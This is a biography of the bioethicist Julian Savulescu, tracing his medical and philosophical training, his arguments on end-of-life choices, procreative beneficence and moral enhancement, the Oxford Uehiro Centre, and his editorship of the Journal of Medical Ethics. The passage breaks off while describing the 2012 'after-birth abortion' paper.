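# Julian Savulescu: a professional biography

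## From medicine to philosophy at Monash, Oxford and Melbourne, 1982 to 2002

Julian Savulescu is an Australian doctor and philosopher who works on practical ethics, the branch of philosophy concerned with how people should act on specific issues such as abortion, poverty or medical treatment. Most of his writing is in bioethics, the practical ethics of medicine and the life sciences. In 2002 he took up Oxford's Uehiro Chair in Practical Ethics, which he still holds, though since August 2022 he has worked mainly at the National University of Singapore. His best-known claim is that parents who can choose among possible children should select the one expected to have the best life.

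He took his degrees at Monash University in Melbourne, where the philosophers Peter Singer and Helga Kuhse had founded the Centre for Human Bioethics in October 1980. It was Australia's first bioethics centre and one of the first in the world. During the 1980s it became well known for work on in-vitro fertilisation (IVF) and other new medical technologies. In 1989 it started one of the world's first master's degrees in bioethics. Singer and Kuhse also founded the journal *Bioethics*, which later published several of Savulescu's early papers.

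### Medical school and Singer's lectures

Savulescu began studying medicine in 1982. Medical students could take an extra subject, and he chose philosophy, where Singer was teaching practical ethics. He recalls in *Getting to know...Julian Savulescu*, a short Monash University staff profile, that he almost gave up medicine for philosophy on the spot.

Singer's way of arguing attracted Savulescu. In Mihailov's *Interview with Julian Săvulescu* (2013), he describes an early lecture in which Singer asked students who accepted abortion why being inside or outside the uterus should affect a baby's right to life. Singer started from a premise his audience already held and showed what else it seemed to commit them to. A student who disliked the conclusion had to find a relevant difference between the two cases or give up the premise. Savulescu compares this to following a piece of mathematics. He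 had never before heard anyone discuss euthanasia, poverty or the treatment of animals by reasoning rather than appealing to authority or a set of rules.

He defends the method by arguing that emotions and intuitions differ between people, so appealing to them cannot settle a disagreement, whereas everybody can reason. An obvious objection is that reasoning needs premises, and people differ about those too. Savulescu partly concedes this to Mihailov, accepting that ethics starts from values that no experiment can justify. He denies that this makes ethics a kind of faith, because values, unlike dogma, can be revised in response to argument.

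Savulescu had gone into medicine intending to become a psychiatrist. Then he met patients with schizophrenia and saw how little the treatments of the time could do for them. A friend likened electroconvulsive therapy to kicking a television that has stopped working. He decided that psychiatry was neither deeply human nor deeply interesting as science, though by 2013 he thought it had improved.

During his medical course he also did laboratory research, and in 1985 he took a Bachelor of Medical Science with first-class honours. He studied the biochemistry behind impaired movement in monkeys exposed to MPTP, a toxin that destroys dopamine-producing cells in the brain and causes symptoms like those of Parkinson's disease. One of his neuroscience supervisors later told him he was glad to see him in practical ethics, because philosophers were always weighing one side against the other, while scientists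 wanted a line of thought that reached a conclusion. Savulescu values his scientific training for similar reasons, and because it lets him talk to scientists in terms they respect. He does not think good practical ethics requires it, since Singer has no scientific background.

His 2025 curriculum vitae, the National University of Singapore's *Professor Julian Savulescu*, lists a dozen student prizes and scholarships and first place in his final year. It dates his medical degree to 1982–1988, but he told the Parliament of Victoria's *Inquiry into end-of-life choices* (2015) that he graduated in 1989. One of the prizes was for the sixth-year examinations of 1988, so he probably finished the course that year and received the degree the next, though the date of the award is uncertain.

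### Good reasons to die

Savulescu then worked as a resident at the Alfred Hospital in Melbourne while studying part-time for a master's in bioethics. His supervisor was Justin Oakley, a philosopher at the Monash centre who works on virtue ethics, the approach that puts good character ahead of rules and consequences. Savulescu started the degree for fun and soon wanted to go further. Singer became his doctoral supervisor, and Savulescu kept working in the emergency department while he wrote his thesis.

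Monash University's *PhD Alumni* page lists Savulescu's thesis, *Good reasons to die*, under Singer's supervision. He gave the Victorian parliament the dates 1990 to 1994 for it, but his curriculum vitae has 1991 to 1994. He may have counted some of the part-time study in the longer period.

In his thesis, Savulescu asked when a wish to die, or to forgo life-sustaining treatment, is rational enough for others to respect. The question is most pressing when patients can no longer decide for themselves. Doctors then ask what the patient would want if she could still judge, and they usually infer the answer from her earlier statements or from an advance directive, a document listing the treatments she would refuse in future. In *Rational Desires and the Limitation of Life-Sustaining Treatment* (1994; abstract on PhilArchive), Savulescu objected that this evidence may not be good enough, because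 what a person has said she wants can differ from what she rationally wants. He held that only a rational desire, or a desire that serves one, expresses her autonomy, meaning her capacity to govern her own life.

He set three conditions for a rational desire. The person must hold it while having all the available relevant facts, making no relevant error of logic, and vividly imagining what the consequences would be like for her.

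Vivid imagination is the hardest of these to achieve. Savulescu argued that several psychological mechanisms keep people from properly judging what life with a disability would be like. A healthy person thinking about paralysis, for instance, may picture everything she would lose but not how she would adapt. Her refusal of treatment could then be competent and clearly expressed but still work against her autonomy. He concluded that doctors who want to respect autonomy must follow patients' rational desires, and he applied this to both competent patients and advance directives.

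Savulescu's standard is demanding. He admitted that rational evaluation is difficult, and few people, ill or well, could be sure of meeting the standard. Letting anyone else apply it is also risky, because a doctor who dislikes a patient's decision can always suspect the patient of a failure of imagination.

A second 1994 paper dealt with patients whose prognosis is unclear. Doctors sometimes let critically ill patients die because they believe the life ahead would not be worth living, but some of those patients might have recovered well enough to value it. However, where the law forbids euthanasia for people whose condition is not terminal, a patient who waits may end up trapped in a life she finds unbearable. Savulescu proposed that doctors continue treatment until they can judge the prognosis better, then offer euthanasia where appropriate. If he was right, a law that permitted euthanasia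 after treatment would give some patients a reason to accept the treatment.

Savulescu's emphasis had shifted by the time he spoke to the Parliament of Victoria in 2015. He said it is a mistake to try to show that a competent adult's life is not worth living, because competent adults have a right to decide for themselves. He wanted the law to uphold a clear and applicable advance directive even if the person it concerns now seems content. His 1994 and 2015 positions are compatible in principle, because people can be free to make a choice that is not fully rational. In practice, however, a doctor who applied the 1994 test would have grounds to doubt many of the directives that the 2015 proposal would uphold. Savulescu told the committee that after 10 or 15 years of work on the subject he still found it very difficult to say which lives are not worth living, which may explain the change. He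 regarded decisions for children and for adults who cannot judge for themselves as the most controversial part of the field.

### Oxford, 1994 to 1997

The Menzies Foundation's *Professor Julian Savulescu* page lists him as its 1994 Scholar in Medicine, funded for a postdoctoral fellowship in applied ethics at Oxford. He held the scholarship until 1997 and used it to study with Derek Parfit, one of the most influential moral philosophers of the period. Parfit had made famous a puzzle about future people that later became central to the dispute over Savulescu's own principle. If a decision determines which people will exist, it is hard to say that the decision makes any of them worse off. Savulescu told Mihailov that Parfit's support was one of the reasons he later won the Oxford chair at a young age.

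From 1995 to 1997, Savulescu was a clinical ethicist in the Clinical Ethics Project at the Oxford Radcliffe Hospitals. One result was a *BMJ* paper, *Are research ethics committees behaving unethically?*, in which Savulescu, Chalmers and Blunt (1996) argued that the committees that approve medical research were behaving unethically by endorsing unnecessary studies. Iain Chalmers directed the UK Cochrane Centre, which promoted the systematic review of medical evidence, and Jennifer Blunt had chaired a research ethics committee in Salford. Their case drew on research synthesis, which combines the results of all earlier studies on a question. If those results already contain the answer, a further trial inconveniences patients and may put them at risk without adding knowledge. A committee that has not checked the earlier results cannot tell whether a proposed trial is needed.

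### The Murdoch Institute

Savulescu returned to Monash in 1997 as a Logan Research Fellow for about a year. Bob Williamson then recruited him to the Murdoch Institute, a genetics research institute at the Royal Children's Hospital in Melbourne. Williamson, who died in October 2026, had run the institute since 1995. According to his entry in the *Encyclopedia of Australian Science and Innovation*, he was the first to clone the human globin genes and took a strong interest in the ethics of genetics.

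Savulescu says that Williamson "really chased" him after noticing that he had a medical degree and was doing philosophy at Oxford. Savulescu did not want the job at first and asked for a very high position. The offer of an associate professorship, generous for someone so junior, persuaded him. When he told Williamson, his new director, that he did not want to talk to the radio, Williamson said that it was part of his job. Savulescu learned to deal with television and newspapers, work alongside scientists and build a team, which philosophers seldom learn to do. He later credited Williamson with teaching him that a person achieves more by supporting a group of younger researchers than by working alone. Savulescu also lists seats on ethics committees at the Royal Children's and Royal Women's hospitals, but gives no dates.

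The dates of Savulescu's Murdoch post are unclear. In his curriculum vitae, he dates his directorship of the institute's ethics programme to 2001–2004. But he gave the institute as his address in *Two worlds apart* in December 1998, and the Academy of Medical Sciences' *Professor Julian Savulescu FMedSci* profile also dates the start of his genetics ethics programmes to 1998. The 2001 date may mark a formal change of title. The 2004 end date is also odd, because he moved to Oxford in 2002 and Science in Public's *From cancer to cars, scholars boost Menzies’ contribution to society* places the directorship before the move. He may have kept the title while abroad. He also lists himself as a professor in the University of Melbourne's medical faculty from 1999, which fits the associate professorship only if he was promoted quickly or shortened the title.

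*Two worlds apart* is a good example of what he had taken from Singer. Orr and Genesen had claimed that doctors should provide futile treatment when a patient requests it because of religious belief. Savulescu argued that if religious belief can justify a request for futile treatment, it can equally justify a request for treatment that is harmful or a poor use of money. He added that an atheist who wanted the same treatment just as strongly would be refused it, which he called morally objectionable discrimination.

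### Procreative beneficence

Working among geneticists, Savulescu saw that genetic selection could influence children's abilities as well as their health, and he began to ask why medical ethics should cover only disease, which is one part of how a life goes. At about the same time, he gave an American medical student a project on doping in sport. He was shocked to learn that doping was common and that it worked, and he thought the rules against it were bad. These two subjects led him to write about human enhancement, the use of technology to improve human capacities beyond the treatment of disease.

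In October 2001, the year before he left Melbourne for the Uehiro Chair, Savulescu published his argument for a principle he named procreative beneficence. It holds that couples, or single people having a child alone, should use the relevant information they have to choose, from the children they could have, one whose life is likely to go at least as well as any of the others' would. He argued that some genes unrelated to disease affect a person's chances of leading the best life, and that parents have a reason to use information about such genes when they decide which child to have. He concluded that they should select the embryo or fetus with the best prospects, considering these genes as well as those that cause disease. His main examples were sex selection and genes for intelligence, and he held that society should permit such choices even if they maintain or increase inequality.

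Suppose a couple has two embryos from IVF and can transfer only one. Tests show that the chance of severe asthma is one in ten for embryo A and four in ten for embryo B, and reveal no other difference. If asthma makes a life worse by some amount *c*, the expected loss is 0.1*c* for A and 0.4*c* for B. A's prospects are better by 0.3*c*, so under the principle the couple should choose A. They might regret it, since A could develop asthma and B might never have done so, but they can act only on what they know. If the tests instead showed the same risks of a poor memory, which is not a disease, Savulescu's conclusion would be the same. If the two embryos had equal prospects, the couple could pick either.

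The principle concerns what parents ought to do and doesn't settle what anyone may force them to do. Savulescu told Mihailov that he values both freedom and wellbeing and strongly defends reproductive liberty, with exceptions. His example of an exception was Cyprus in the 1980s, where the church required couples to take a carrier test for thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder, before it would marry them. Couples could decide for themselves what to do with the result. He thought this loss of freedom was justified because the disease was consuming, as he remembered it, about half of the health budget.

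Rebecca Bennett, a British bioethicist, attacks the foundation of the principle. If the couple choose embryo B, and the child has asthma and a life well worth living, that child cannot complain, because the alternative was never to exist. The child who would have come from embryo A cannot complain either, because there is no such person. Nobody is worse off, so Savulescu needs the idea of impersonal harm, which is that a choice can be wrong because it brings about a worse life in place of a better one, even if it harms no one in particular. Bennett grants that this idea is intuitively very appealing, but argues that it has nothing else in its favour. She offers a simpler explanation for the intuition, which is that people mistake their preference for a healthy child for a moral duty. She also objects that the principle places a lower moral value on disabled people.

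In *Wrongs, preferences and the selection of children*, Herissone-Kelly (2012) agrees with Bennett that Savulescu's principle states no genuine moral obligation, but he is not persuaded by her argument. He finds her case against impersonal harm either weak or question-begging, and sees too little reason to believe that the intuitions behind the principle are mere preferences. Her case risks circularity because concluding that nothing wrong has happened, on the grounds that no one is worse off, assumes that every wrong has a victim, which defenders of impersonal harm deny.

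Bennett's position seems more convincing in some cases than in others. When the difference in the risk of asthma is small, it is easy to believe that the couple are following a preference, and talk of a moral obligation sounds heavy-handed. If the child from embryo B would instead have a life of great suffering, only just worth living, and the couple chose B on a whim, most people would say that they had done something wrong, and Bennett has to explain away that reaction too. But this gives Savulescu only limited support, because someone can accept that parents should avoid a very bad life for their child and still deny that they must seek the best one.

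Clinics can now screen embryos for polygenic traits, which depend on many genes. A 2026 review, *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, found that supporters of this screening still often invoke procreative beneficence. It also cites interviews with patients who worried about how people would feel if the "best" embryo did not lead to a pregnancy.

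## The Oxford Uehiro Centre and its research programmes, 2002 to 2022

### The Uehiro Chair

In February 2001 the University of Oxford advertised a Uehiro Professorship of Applied Ethics, to start that October or later. The notice, published in the Cambridge University Reporter as *Uehiro Professorship of Applied Ethics* (2001), described a five-year post with an unpaid fellowship at St Cross College. Oxford then taught applied ethics separately in theology, philosophy and the medical school. The new professor was to contribute to all three, promote the subject across the university and work closely with Ethox, Oxford's centre for ethics and communication in health care.

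These duties suited Savulescu, a philosopher with a medical degree. In *Interview with Julian Săvulescu*, he says he got the chair at 37 with a good deal of luck and the support of Parfit and the American philosopher Jeff McMahan. Times Higher Education announced that he would start in July as the first Uehiro professor of applied ethics. The post later became the Uehiro Chair in Practical Ethics, and he has held it far longer than the original five years.

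Savulescu is the first holder of the chair, although some biographies make him the second, after the Oxford philosopher Roger Crisp. Crisp himself recalls, in the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025), that the Uehiro Foundation on Ethics and Education decided to fund the professorship after talks with Oxford in the late 1990s, and that Savulescu has held it ever since. The biographies probably confuse the chair with Crisp's post at St Anne's College, which lists him as its Uehiro Fellow and Tutor in Philosophy until he retired in 2025.

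### The Uehiro Centre and its grants

The Uehiro Foundation is a Japanese charity. According to Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, the educator Eiji Uehiro founded it in 1987, inspired by his father's survival of the atomic bombing of Hiroshima. Savulescu wanted practical ethics to be more firmly established in the university than one professor could make it, and he persuaded the foundation to pay for a research centre too. He founded the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics within the Faculty of Philosophy in 2003. The foundation supported a core of research staff and helped pay for visiting scholars, conferences and exchanges with Japan. He regards the Centre as his biggest achievement up to 2013, and says that keeping the donors' support took good research and an effort to understand Japanese culture.

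With this core in place, Savulescu could bid for larger grants from elsewhere. The Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics' *Annual Report 2017-18* (2018) put the Centre's current external awards at £7.16 million. His curriculum vitae, published by the National University of Singapore, lists over £23 million in awards and donations under his direct leadership across his career. Some of its dates for the main programmes differ from those on the programmes' own pages.

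| Programme | Funder | Dates in the funders' and Oxford's records | Dates in his curriculum vitae |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Science and Ethics | Oxford Martin School | June 2005 to September 2012 | 2005–2015 |
| Oxford Centre for Neuroethics | Wellcome | 2008–2013 | 2008–2013 |
| Responsibility and Health Care | Wellcome | Awarded 2014; July 2015 to January 2022 | 2015–2021 |
| Collective Responsibility for Infectious Disease | Oxford Martin School | October 2015 to October 2022 | 2014–2022 |
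| Wellcome Centre for Ethics and Humanities | Wellcome | Launched October 2017 | 2017–2024 |

The first of these began as the Program on the Ethics of the New Biosciences, a term that covered stem cell science, cloning, artificial reproduction and the new genetics. The *Institute for Science and Ethics* page of the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics lists its three questions: what limits to place on such research and its uses, how to prevent unethical research, and how to help ethical research progress. In practice, its members worked on a wider range of topics. In a 2006 *BMJ* article, Savulescu argued that doctors should not refuse patients legal and beneficial treatment on grounds of conscience. In 2010, he and Bennett Foddy argued that the evidence does not show that addicts lose control of themselves, so others should presume that they act autonomously.

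The neuroethics centre also studied addiction. Neuroethics covers the ethical questions that brain science raises and what brain science shows about moral judgement. Times Higher Education's *University of Oxford* (2008) reported a Wellcome grant of more than £800,000 for the centre, the first of its kind in the UK. Savulescu describes it in his curriculum vitae as the first in Europe. The centre's researchers asked whether healthy people may use drugs or devices to think better, how to tell whether a severely brain-damaged patient is conscious, and whether neuroscience can help decide who is responsible for a crime.

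The next two programmes both dealt with responsibility. Savulescu's Wellcome Senior Investigator award concerned individuals, and whether patients whose choices contributed to their illness should wait behind those who were merely unlucky when treatment is scarce. The Centre's *Responsibility and Healthcare* sets out the difficulties: genes, upbringing and surroundings shape people's choices, and a policy of blame may fall hardest on groups who already suffer stigma. In a 2019 paper, Ben Davies and Savulescu argued that a health system based on mutual support may charge some patients or give them lower priority, but only if those patients have first had a real opportunity to improve their health and society holds everyone to similar standards. To meet these conditions, a health service would have to offer a great deal of help before it could penalise anyone.

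Savulescu led the infectious disease programme with the biologist Angela McLean and the historian Mark Harrison. The Oxford Martin School's *The Oxford Martin Programme on Collective Responsibility for Infectious Disease* describes its subject as the human factor in epidemics, such as vaccine refusal and the overuse of antibiotics. Millions of prescriptions together make bacteria resistant, though each one contributes almost nothing. Giubilini and Savulescu applied the duty of easy rescue to this problem. Under this duty, people must prevent serious harm to others when they can do so with little sacrifice. An otherwise healthy patient with a mild infection that will clear up by itself can forgo antibiotics while giving up little. They concluded that the state may restrict such patients' access to the drugs, provided it compensates them adequately.

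The programme was still running when the COVID-19 pandemic began, and its members quickly began working on questions about ventilators, lockdowns and vaccines. According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics' *Annual Report 2021-22* (2022), researchers there lobbied against compulsory vaccination for health workers, particularly those already immune from infection, and the UK dropped the policy. Many others also opposed the mandate, so the government's reversal cannot be credited to Savulescu's team alone.

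The Wellcome Centre for Ethics and Humanities was the largest of these ventures. It opened with £3.9 million from Wellcome and was the only ethics centre among the 14 such centres Wellcome had funded, most of which were in science. Historians, psychiatrists, public health researchers and philosophers worked there on how ethical methods and principles should change as science changes people's understanding of themselves. Savulescu stayed on as a co-director after moving to Singapore, as Daily Nous' *Savulescu from Oxford to NUS* reported. His curriculum vitae gives 2024 as the end of the role, but older biographies, including one at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, still list it as current.

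### Medical ethics and moral psychology

Savulescu did much of his work at Oxford with others. One early collaborator was Tony Hope, the psychiatrist who founded Ethox. Savulescu, Hope and Judith Hendrick wrote *Medical Ethics and Law: The Core Curriculum*, a textbook for medical students first published in 2003. According to Savulescu's curriculum vitae, the third edition is a standard text in UK medical schools.

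Dominic Wilkinson, a specialist in newborn intensive care who became the Centre's director of medical ethics, worked with Savulescu on the treatment of children. Their best-known joint work began with a disagreement over the case of Charlie Gard, a British baby with a rare and fatal mitochondrial disorder. In 2017 his doctors asked a court for permission to withdraw life support, while his parents wanted to take him to the United States for experimental treatment. The doctors and parents largely agreed on the medical facts but disagreed about what kind of life is worth living and how much suffering a small chance of survival could justify.

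Savulescu sided with the parents and Wilkinson with the doctors. In 1994 Savulescu had similarly proposed that doctors should treat patients with an uncertain prognosis first and decide later. The two published their opposing cases in *The Lancet*, then together developed a procedure for handling such conflicts in *Ethics, Conflict and Medical Treatment for Children* (2018). The book's subtitle, *From Disagreement to Dissensus*, refers to accepting that reasonable people may go on disagreeing about what is best for a child. They also stressed that a public health system cannot pay for every treatment that might help. This point separates two easily confused reasons for refusing parents' requests: that the treatment would harm the child, and that it would use resources other patients need.

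Savulescu also wrote about lives worth living with Guy Kahane, a philosopher who has worked with him since at least 2006. That year, brain scans suggested that a woman whom doctors considered vegetative could follow an instruction to imagine playing tennis. In *Brain Damage and the Moral Significance of Consciousness* (2009), Kahane and Savulescu argued that such a discovery could be a reason to stop treatment, although many people would take it as a reason to keep the patient alive. A patient with no consciousness cannot suffer, but one who is aware and unable to move or communicate may be living a life she would hate. The argument depends on what her experience is like, which a scan showing that she is conscious does not reveal.

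Their other main subject was moral psychology. Utilitarianism is the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing overall. Researchers had often measured people's sympathy for it by asking whether they would kill one person to save several, and people who said yes also tended to score higher for psychopathic traits. Kahane, Savulescu, Jim Everett, Nadira Faber and others thought these dilemmas measured sympathy for only half of the theory, because utilitarianism also requires people to care about strangers as much as about themselves and their families.

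They built a questionnaire, the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, that measures the two attitudes separately, and found the attitudes largely independent in the general public. People who accepted harming one person for the greater good scored lower on empathic concern and higher on psychopathic traits. Those who endorsed impartial concern for everyone scored higher on empathy, identification with all of humanity and religiosity. The results undermine the claim that people drawn to utilitarianism are generally cold, though they do not bear on whether utilitarianism is true.

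### Human enhancement

Savulescu and Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, edited *Human Enhancement* (2009), a collection by supporters and critics of enhancement. In it, the Manchester bioethicist John Harris argued that enhancing people is a moral obligation, while Michael Sandel of Harvard attacked the wish to perfect children and athletes.

In 2008 Savulescu and Anders Sandberg suggested that couples might use drugs to strengthen their marriage. Savulescu developed the idea with Brian Earp, who works in both philosophy and psychology, and their book *Love Drugs* came out in 2020. They argued that medication could usefully complement a relationship, and that it might also help someone fall out of love, for example with an abusive partner. A partner or family could also control someone by pressing them to take such a drug, so it matters a great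 deal whether the choice is their own.

Thomas Douglas trained in medicine in New Zealand, came to Oxford to study philosophy and later became the Centre's director of research. In 2014 he, Savulescu, Hannah Maslen and others wrote a policy paper on devices that stimulate the brain to improve thinking. Companies could sell these devices to healthy people without meeting the safety standards for medical equipment. They proposed regulating the devices under the same rules as medical equipment.

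Douglas's own early research concerned moral enhancement, the improvement of people's motives or conduct, by biological means. His 2008 article *Moral Enhancement* argued that a person may sometimes permissibly use biomedical means to weaken emotions that interfere with acting well, such as racial aversion or violent aggression. Four years later Savulescu, Kahane and others published an experiment on racial aversion. They gave 36 white volunteers either propranolol, a common heart drug, or a placebo. Those who took the drug showed less automatic racial bias on a computer test, but their stated attitudes did not change. The experiment was small and did not test behaviour, so it is weak evidence that a drug can make people act better.

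### The argument for moral enhancement

Savulescu made his most ambitious case for moral enhancement with the Swedish philosopher Ingmar Persson. The Centre credits their 2008 article, *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement*, with launching the field. Douglas deserves some of the credit, because his article appeared in the same issue of the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*. Persson and Savulescu expanded their argument in *Unfit for the Future* (2012).

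Persson and Savulescu began with the claim that it is easier to do great harm than equally great good. A driver can kill several people in seconds but will seldom have the chance to save as many. Scientific advances increase the power to harm and give it to more people, so a small group may eventually be able to make a weapon that once required a state. They feared what they called ultimate harm, an event that makes worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever. In 2008 they concluded that making people cleverer could be dangerous, because it would speed up scientific advances without improving anyone's motives.

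The risk grows with the number of people able to make such a weapon. Suppose each of them has a one-in-a-million chance of using it in a given year, independently of the others. With 1,000 such people, the chance that at least one uses it that year is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000, or about one in a thousand. With ten million, it is over 99.99 per cent.

People evolved their moral dispositions in small groups with simple technology, where they could affect only those nearby and only for a short time. They still care most about family and friends, care less about the distant future, and respond only weakly to the number of people who suffer. They also feel more responsible for harm they cause than for harm they allow, and barely responsible for harm to which millions of others contribute. Climate change involves nearly all of these weaknesses, since each person's emissions are trivial and most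 of the victims are far away or not yet born.

Persson and Savulescu did not expect liberal democracies to correct the problem. Politicians need votes, and voters with these dispositions will not readily accept a lower standard of living for the sake of strangers. Liberal states also protect privacy, which makes it harder to find a terrorist before an attack. Traditional moral education might change people's motives, but it has worked slowly over thousands of years, while technology has advanced quickly. Altruism and a sense of justice partly depend on biology, so Persson and Savulescu concluded that research into strengthening them biologically, in addition to education, is urgent. In 2008 they also suggested that safe moral enhancements should be compulsory, because the people who most need them would be the least likely to take them.

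The argument is stronger for climate change than for weapons. If a treatment halved everyone's chance of using the weapon in the example above, the annual risk of an attack with ten million potential users would still be about 99.3 per cent. An enhancement would have to be nearly perfect and nearly universal to stop a lone attacker, whereas a modest improvement in the average voter could be enough to pass a carbon tax.

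Harris, who had defended other enhancements, objected to this one in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011). He argued that goodness requires the freedom to do wrong, an idea he took from Milton's *Paradise Lost*. In his view, if a treatment made people unable to act badly, they would deserve no credit for acting well. He preferred to improve people's reasoning and knowledge so that they could see what is right and choose it.

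Persson and Savulescu replied that a morally enhanced person would be like someone who is already good. A kind woman who could never bring herself to torture an animal is no less free than a cruel one, because she acts on her own reasons. They also considered a harder case, the God Machine, an imaginary computer that reads everyone's thoughts and changes a person's mind when she is about to commit a grave wrong such as murder. The machine would not affect most people, because most never form such an intention. They argued that even if it took away some freedom, preventing murders might be worth the loss, since freedom is only one value among others.

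Their reply works well against Harris for treatments that strengthen sympathy without changing how people deliberate. The God Machine is different because the would-be murderer no longer acts on her own reasons. The comparison with naturally kind people also does not justify compulsion, because a person could be free after a treatment and still object that nobody asked her permission.

Norbert Paulo and Jan Christoph Bublitz raised a political version of this worry in *How (not) to argue for moral enhancement* (2019). A democratic government gets its authority from the will of its citizens. If most citizens were so morally deficient that the state had to alter them, the state would be manipulating the will that is supposed to authorise it. Paulo and Bublitz concluded that a large, state-run and partly compulsory programme would be undemocratic.

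Persson and Savulescu published *The duty to be morally enhanced* in the same journal that year. They argued that people have a duty to develop and use safe, affordable means, including biomedical ones, of making themselves more likely to do what they ought to do. Individuals can have such a duty without the state enforcing it, so the argument avoids the objection more than it answers it. *Unfit for the Future* contains the beginnings of a better answer. Citizens with stronger moral motives could vote for the necessary sacrifices themselves, and a democracy would then not have to choose between disaster and authoritarian rule. If a majority knowingly voted for enhancement, the charge of manipulation would be much weaker, though not for a minority forced to take part. But voters too short-sighted to accept a carbon tax may also be too short-sighted to vote for a treatment that would make them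 accept it. Persson and Savulescu acknowledged that morally imperfect people would have to develop and apply the remedy, and they have no full solution to this difficulty.

### Teaching and public work

In 2018 the Centre started a part-time master's degree in practical ethics under Kahane's direction, with 55 applicants for the first 15 places. The Academy of Medical Sciences notes that the degree's students have included staff of Apple, Google and OpenAI as well as people from medicine, law and government. According to Savulescu's curriculum vitae, the degree had 162 enrolments by 2025, and he has supervised 33 doctoral students.

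The Centre also wrote for people outside universities through its blog, *Practical Ethics in the News*, which reached over 3.5 million readers according to Savulescu's curriculum vitae. In addition to editing the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, Savulescu was the founding editor of the *Journal of Practical Ethics*, which is free to read, and he handed the leading role there to Douglas in 2018. From 2020 to 2022 he belonged to the medical ethics expert group of the UK Infected Blood Inquiry, which investigated how the National Health Service came to give patients contaminated blood and blood products.

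Savulescu kept up his ties with Melbourne throughout. He was a visiting professor at Monash from 2010 to 2018, and in 2017 he took visiting posts at the Murdoch Children's Research Institute and Melbourne Law School. According to his Oxford Uehiro Centre profile, he spent four months a year at the institute, setting up a programme in biomedical ethics. In August 2022 he left for Singapore, and Crisp succeeded him as director of the Uehiro Centre.

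## Editing the Journal of Medical Ethics, 2001 to 2018

Savulescu also edited the *Journal of Medical Ethics* (JME), one of the leading journals in its field, for about ten years over two separate terms. The Institute of Medical Ethics, a British charity, owns it jointly with BMJ, a publishing company that belongs to the British Medical Association. The owners leave the editor free to decide what to publish. The journal's readers include doctors, other health workers and philosophers.

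Raanan Gillon, a general practitioner with a philosophy degree, edited the JME for 20 years before Savulescu. When Gillon stepped down, his associate editor Tony Hope, later Savulescu's co-author, wrote an editorial about him titled *Raanan Gillon*. Hope expected the journal to struggle to attract good philosophy without losing its general medical readers as articles in medical ethics grew more sophisticated. Savulescu mainly broadened the journal in his first term and tried to make it more philosophically rigorous in his second.

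### The first term, 2001 to 2004

Gillon retired in April 2001. Savulescu (2001) introduced himself as the new editor in *Future directions of the journal* and noted that the JME already had the highest impact of any journal in medical ethics. He was still working in Melbourne, and the post was a great opportunity at that stage of his career.

Later that year, in *A new structure for the Journal of Medical Ethics*, Savulescu (2001) announced special sections on clinical ethics, research ethics, global medical ethics, law and the teaching of ethics. Medical students could contribute essays. In another new section, Current Controversies, people from several disciplines would comment informally on an issue of public interest. This section and the leading article would be free to read online, because Savulescu wanted to encourage informed public debate.

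Søren Holm and John Harris took over in 2004. In their first editorial, *The old order changeth yielding place to new* (2004), they wrote that the JME had the highest impact factor in bioethics, applied philosophy and medical ethics. They credited Gillon and the founding editor, Alastair Campbell, as well as Savulescu.

Savulescu's curriculum vitae, published by the National University of Singapore, dates his first term to 1998–2002, but the journal's editorials contradict those dates. Another biography from the university credits him with 12 years as editor over the two terms. The editorials support about three years in the first and seven in the second.

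### The second term, 2011 to 2018

By 2011 Savulescu had a chair and a research centre and no longer needed the editorship for his career. He explained his return in *Julian Savulescu, editor of JME*, a 2015 interview with Xavier Symons of BioEdge, an online bioethics news service. He said that publishing in medical ethics frustrated him and that he had a group of talented young ethicists who wanted to improve the philosophical quality of the field.

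The main innovation was the feature article. In *JME Mach X*, Savulescu (2011) promised one in every second issue, each a significant original contribution of up to 7,000 words. The editors would usually commission these articles, publish two or three commentaries with each, and make them free to read. Authors could be more philosophical than usual but had to use non-technical language that an intelligent lay reader could follow, which was one answer to Hope's problem. Later editors kept the format. On average, feature articles have been cited twice as often as the journal's ordinary articles, though free access may explain some of the difference.

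Savulescu also changed how the editors chose papers. They discussed every paper at a weekly meeting before accepting or rejecting it, and he encouraged them to compare it with work they had previously published or turned down. Peer review troubled him because two experts could reach completely different verdicts on the same article. Reviewers already did not know who had written a paper, and he wanted to move towards "triple blinding", which would hide the author's name from the editors as well. By 2015, only the handling editor knew who had written or reviewed a paper when the committee discussed it, although in a small field an editor may recognise an author from the argument.

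According to Savulescu, the journal accepted about half of all submissions when his team took over and about a quarter by 2015. The journal later reported higher acceptance rates of 38 per cent for 2020 and 32 per cent for 2023.

In May 2012 the Journal of Medical Ethics listed eight associate editors. Thomas Douglas, Bennett Foddy, Guy Kahane and Dominic Wilkinson all wrote papers with Savulescu at some point. The others were Imogen Goold, Russell Powell, Mark Sheehan and Kenneth Boyd, a clergyman and emeritus professor of medical ethics who had been a deputy editor under Harris and Holm.

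Because so many of Savulescu's collaborators ran the journal, it might have come to favour his views. When Symons asked whether it had a utilitarian or transhumanist slant, Savulescu said it had none and that his associate editors included virtue ethicists, practising Catholics and a theologian. He accepted that the JME published a lot on human enhancement, partly because people were submitting papers on it. He also thought ethicists should study such problems before doctors face them, as ethicists had done with gene therapy in the 1980s and 1990s.

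### "After-birth abortion"

Early in 2012 the JME published online "After-birth abortion: why should the baby live?", a paper by Alberto Giubilini and Francesca Minerva, two Italian philosophers working in Melbourne. The title echoes *Should the Baby Live?*, a 1985 book on disabled newborns by Helga Kuhse and Peter Singer.

Giubilini and Minerva took their definition of a person from the philosopher Michael Tooley. A person, in this sense, can value her own existence enough that losing it would be a loss to her. Neither a fetus nor a newborn can do this, so on their view neither has a right to life. They held that the potential to become a person makes no difference, because if parents kill a newborn, the person it would have become never exists and so cannot be harmed.

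That leaves the interests of people who already exist, above all the parents. Giubilini and Minerva argued that adoption is not always best for them. They concluded that when the family's wellbeing is at risk, killing a newborn, even a healthy one, should be permissible wherever abortion is. They set no age limit for such cases, because it would depend on how newborns develop neurologically.

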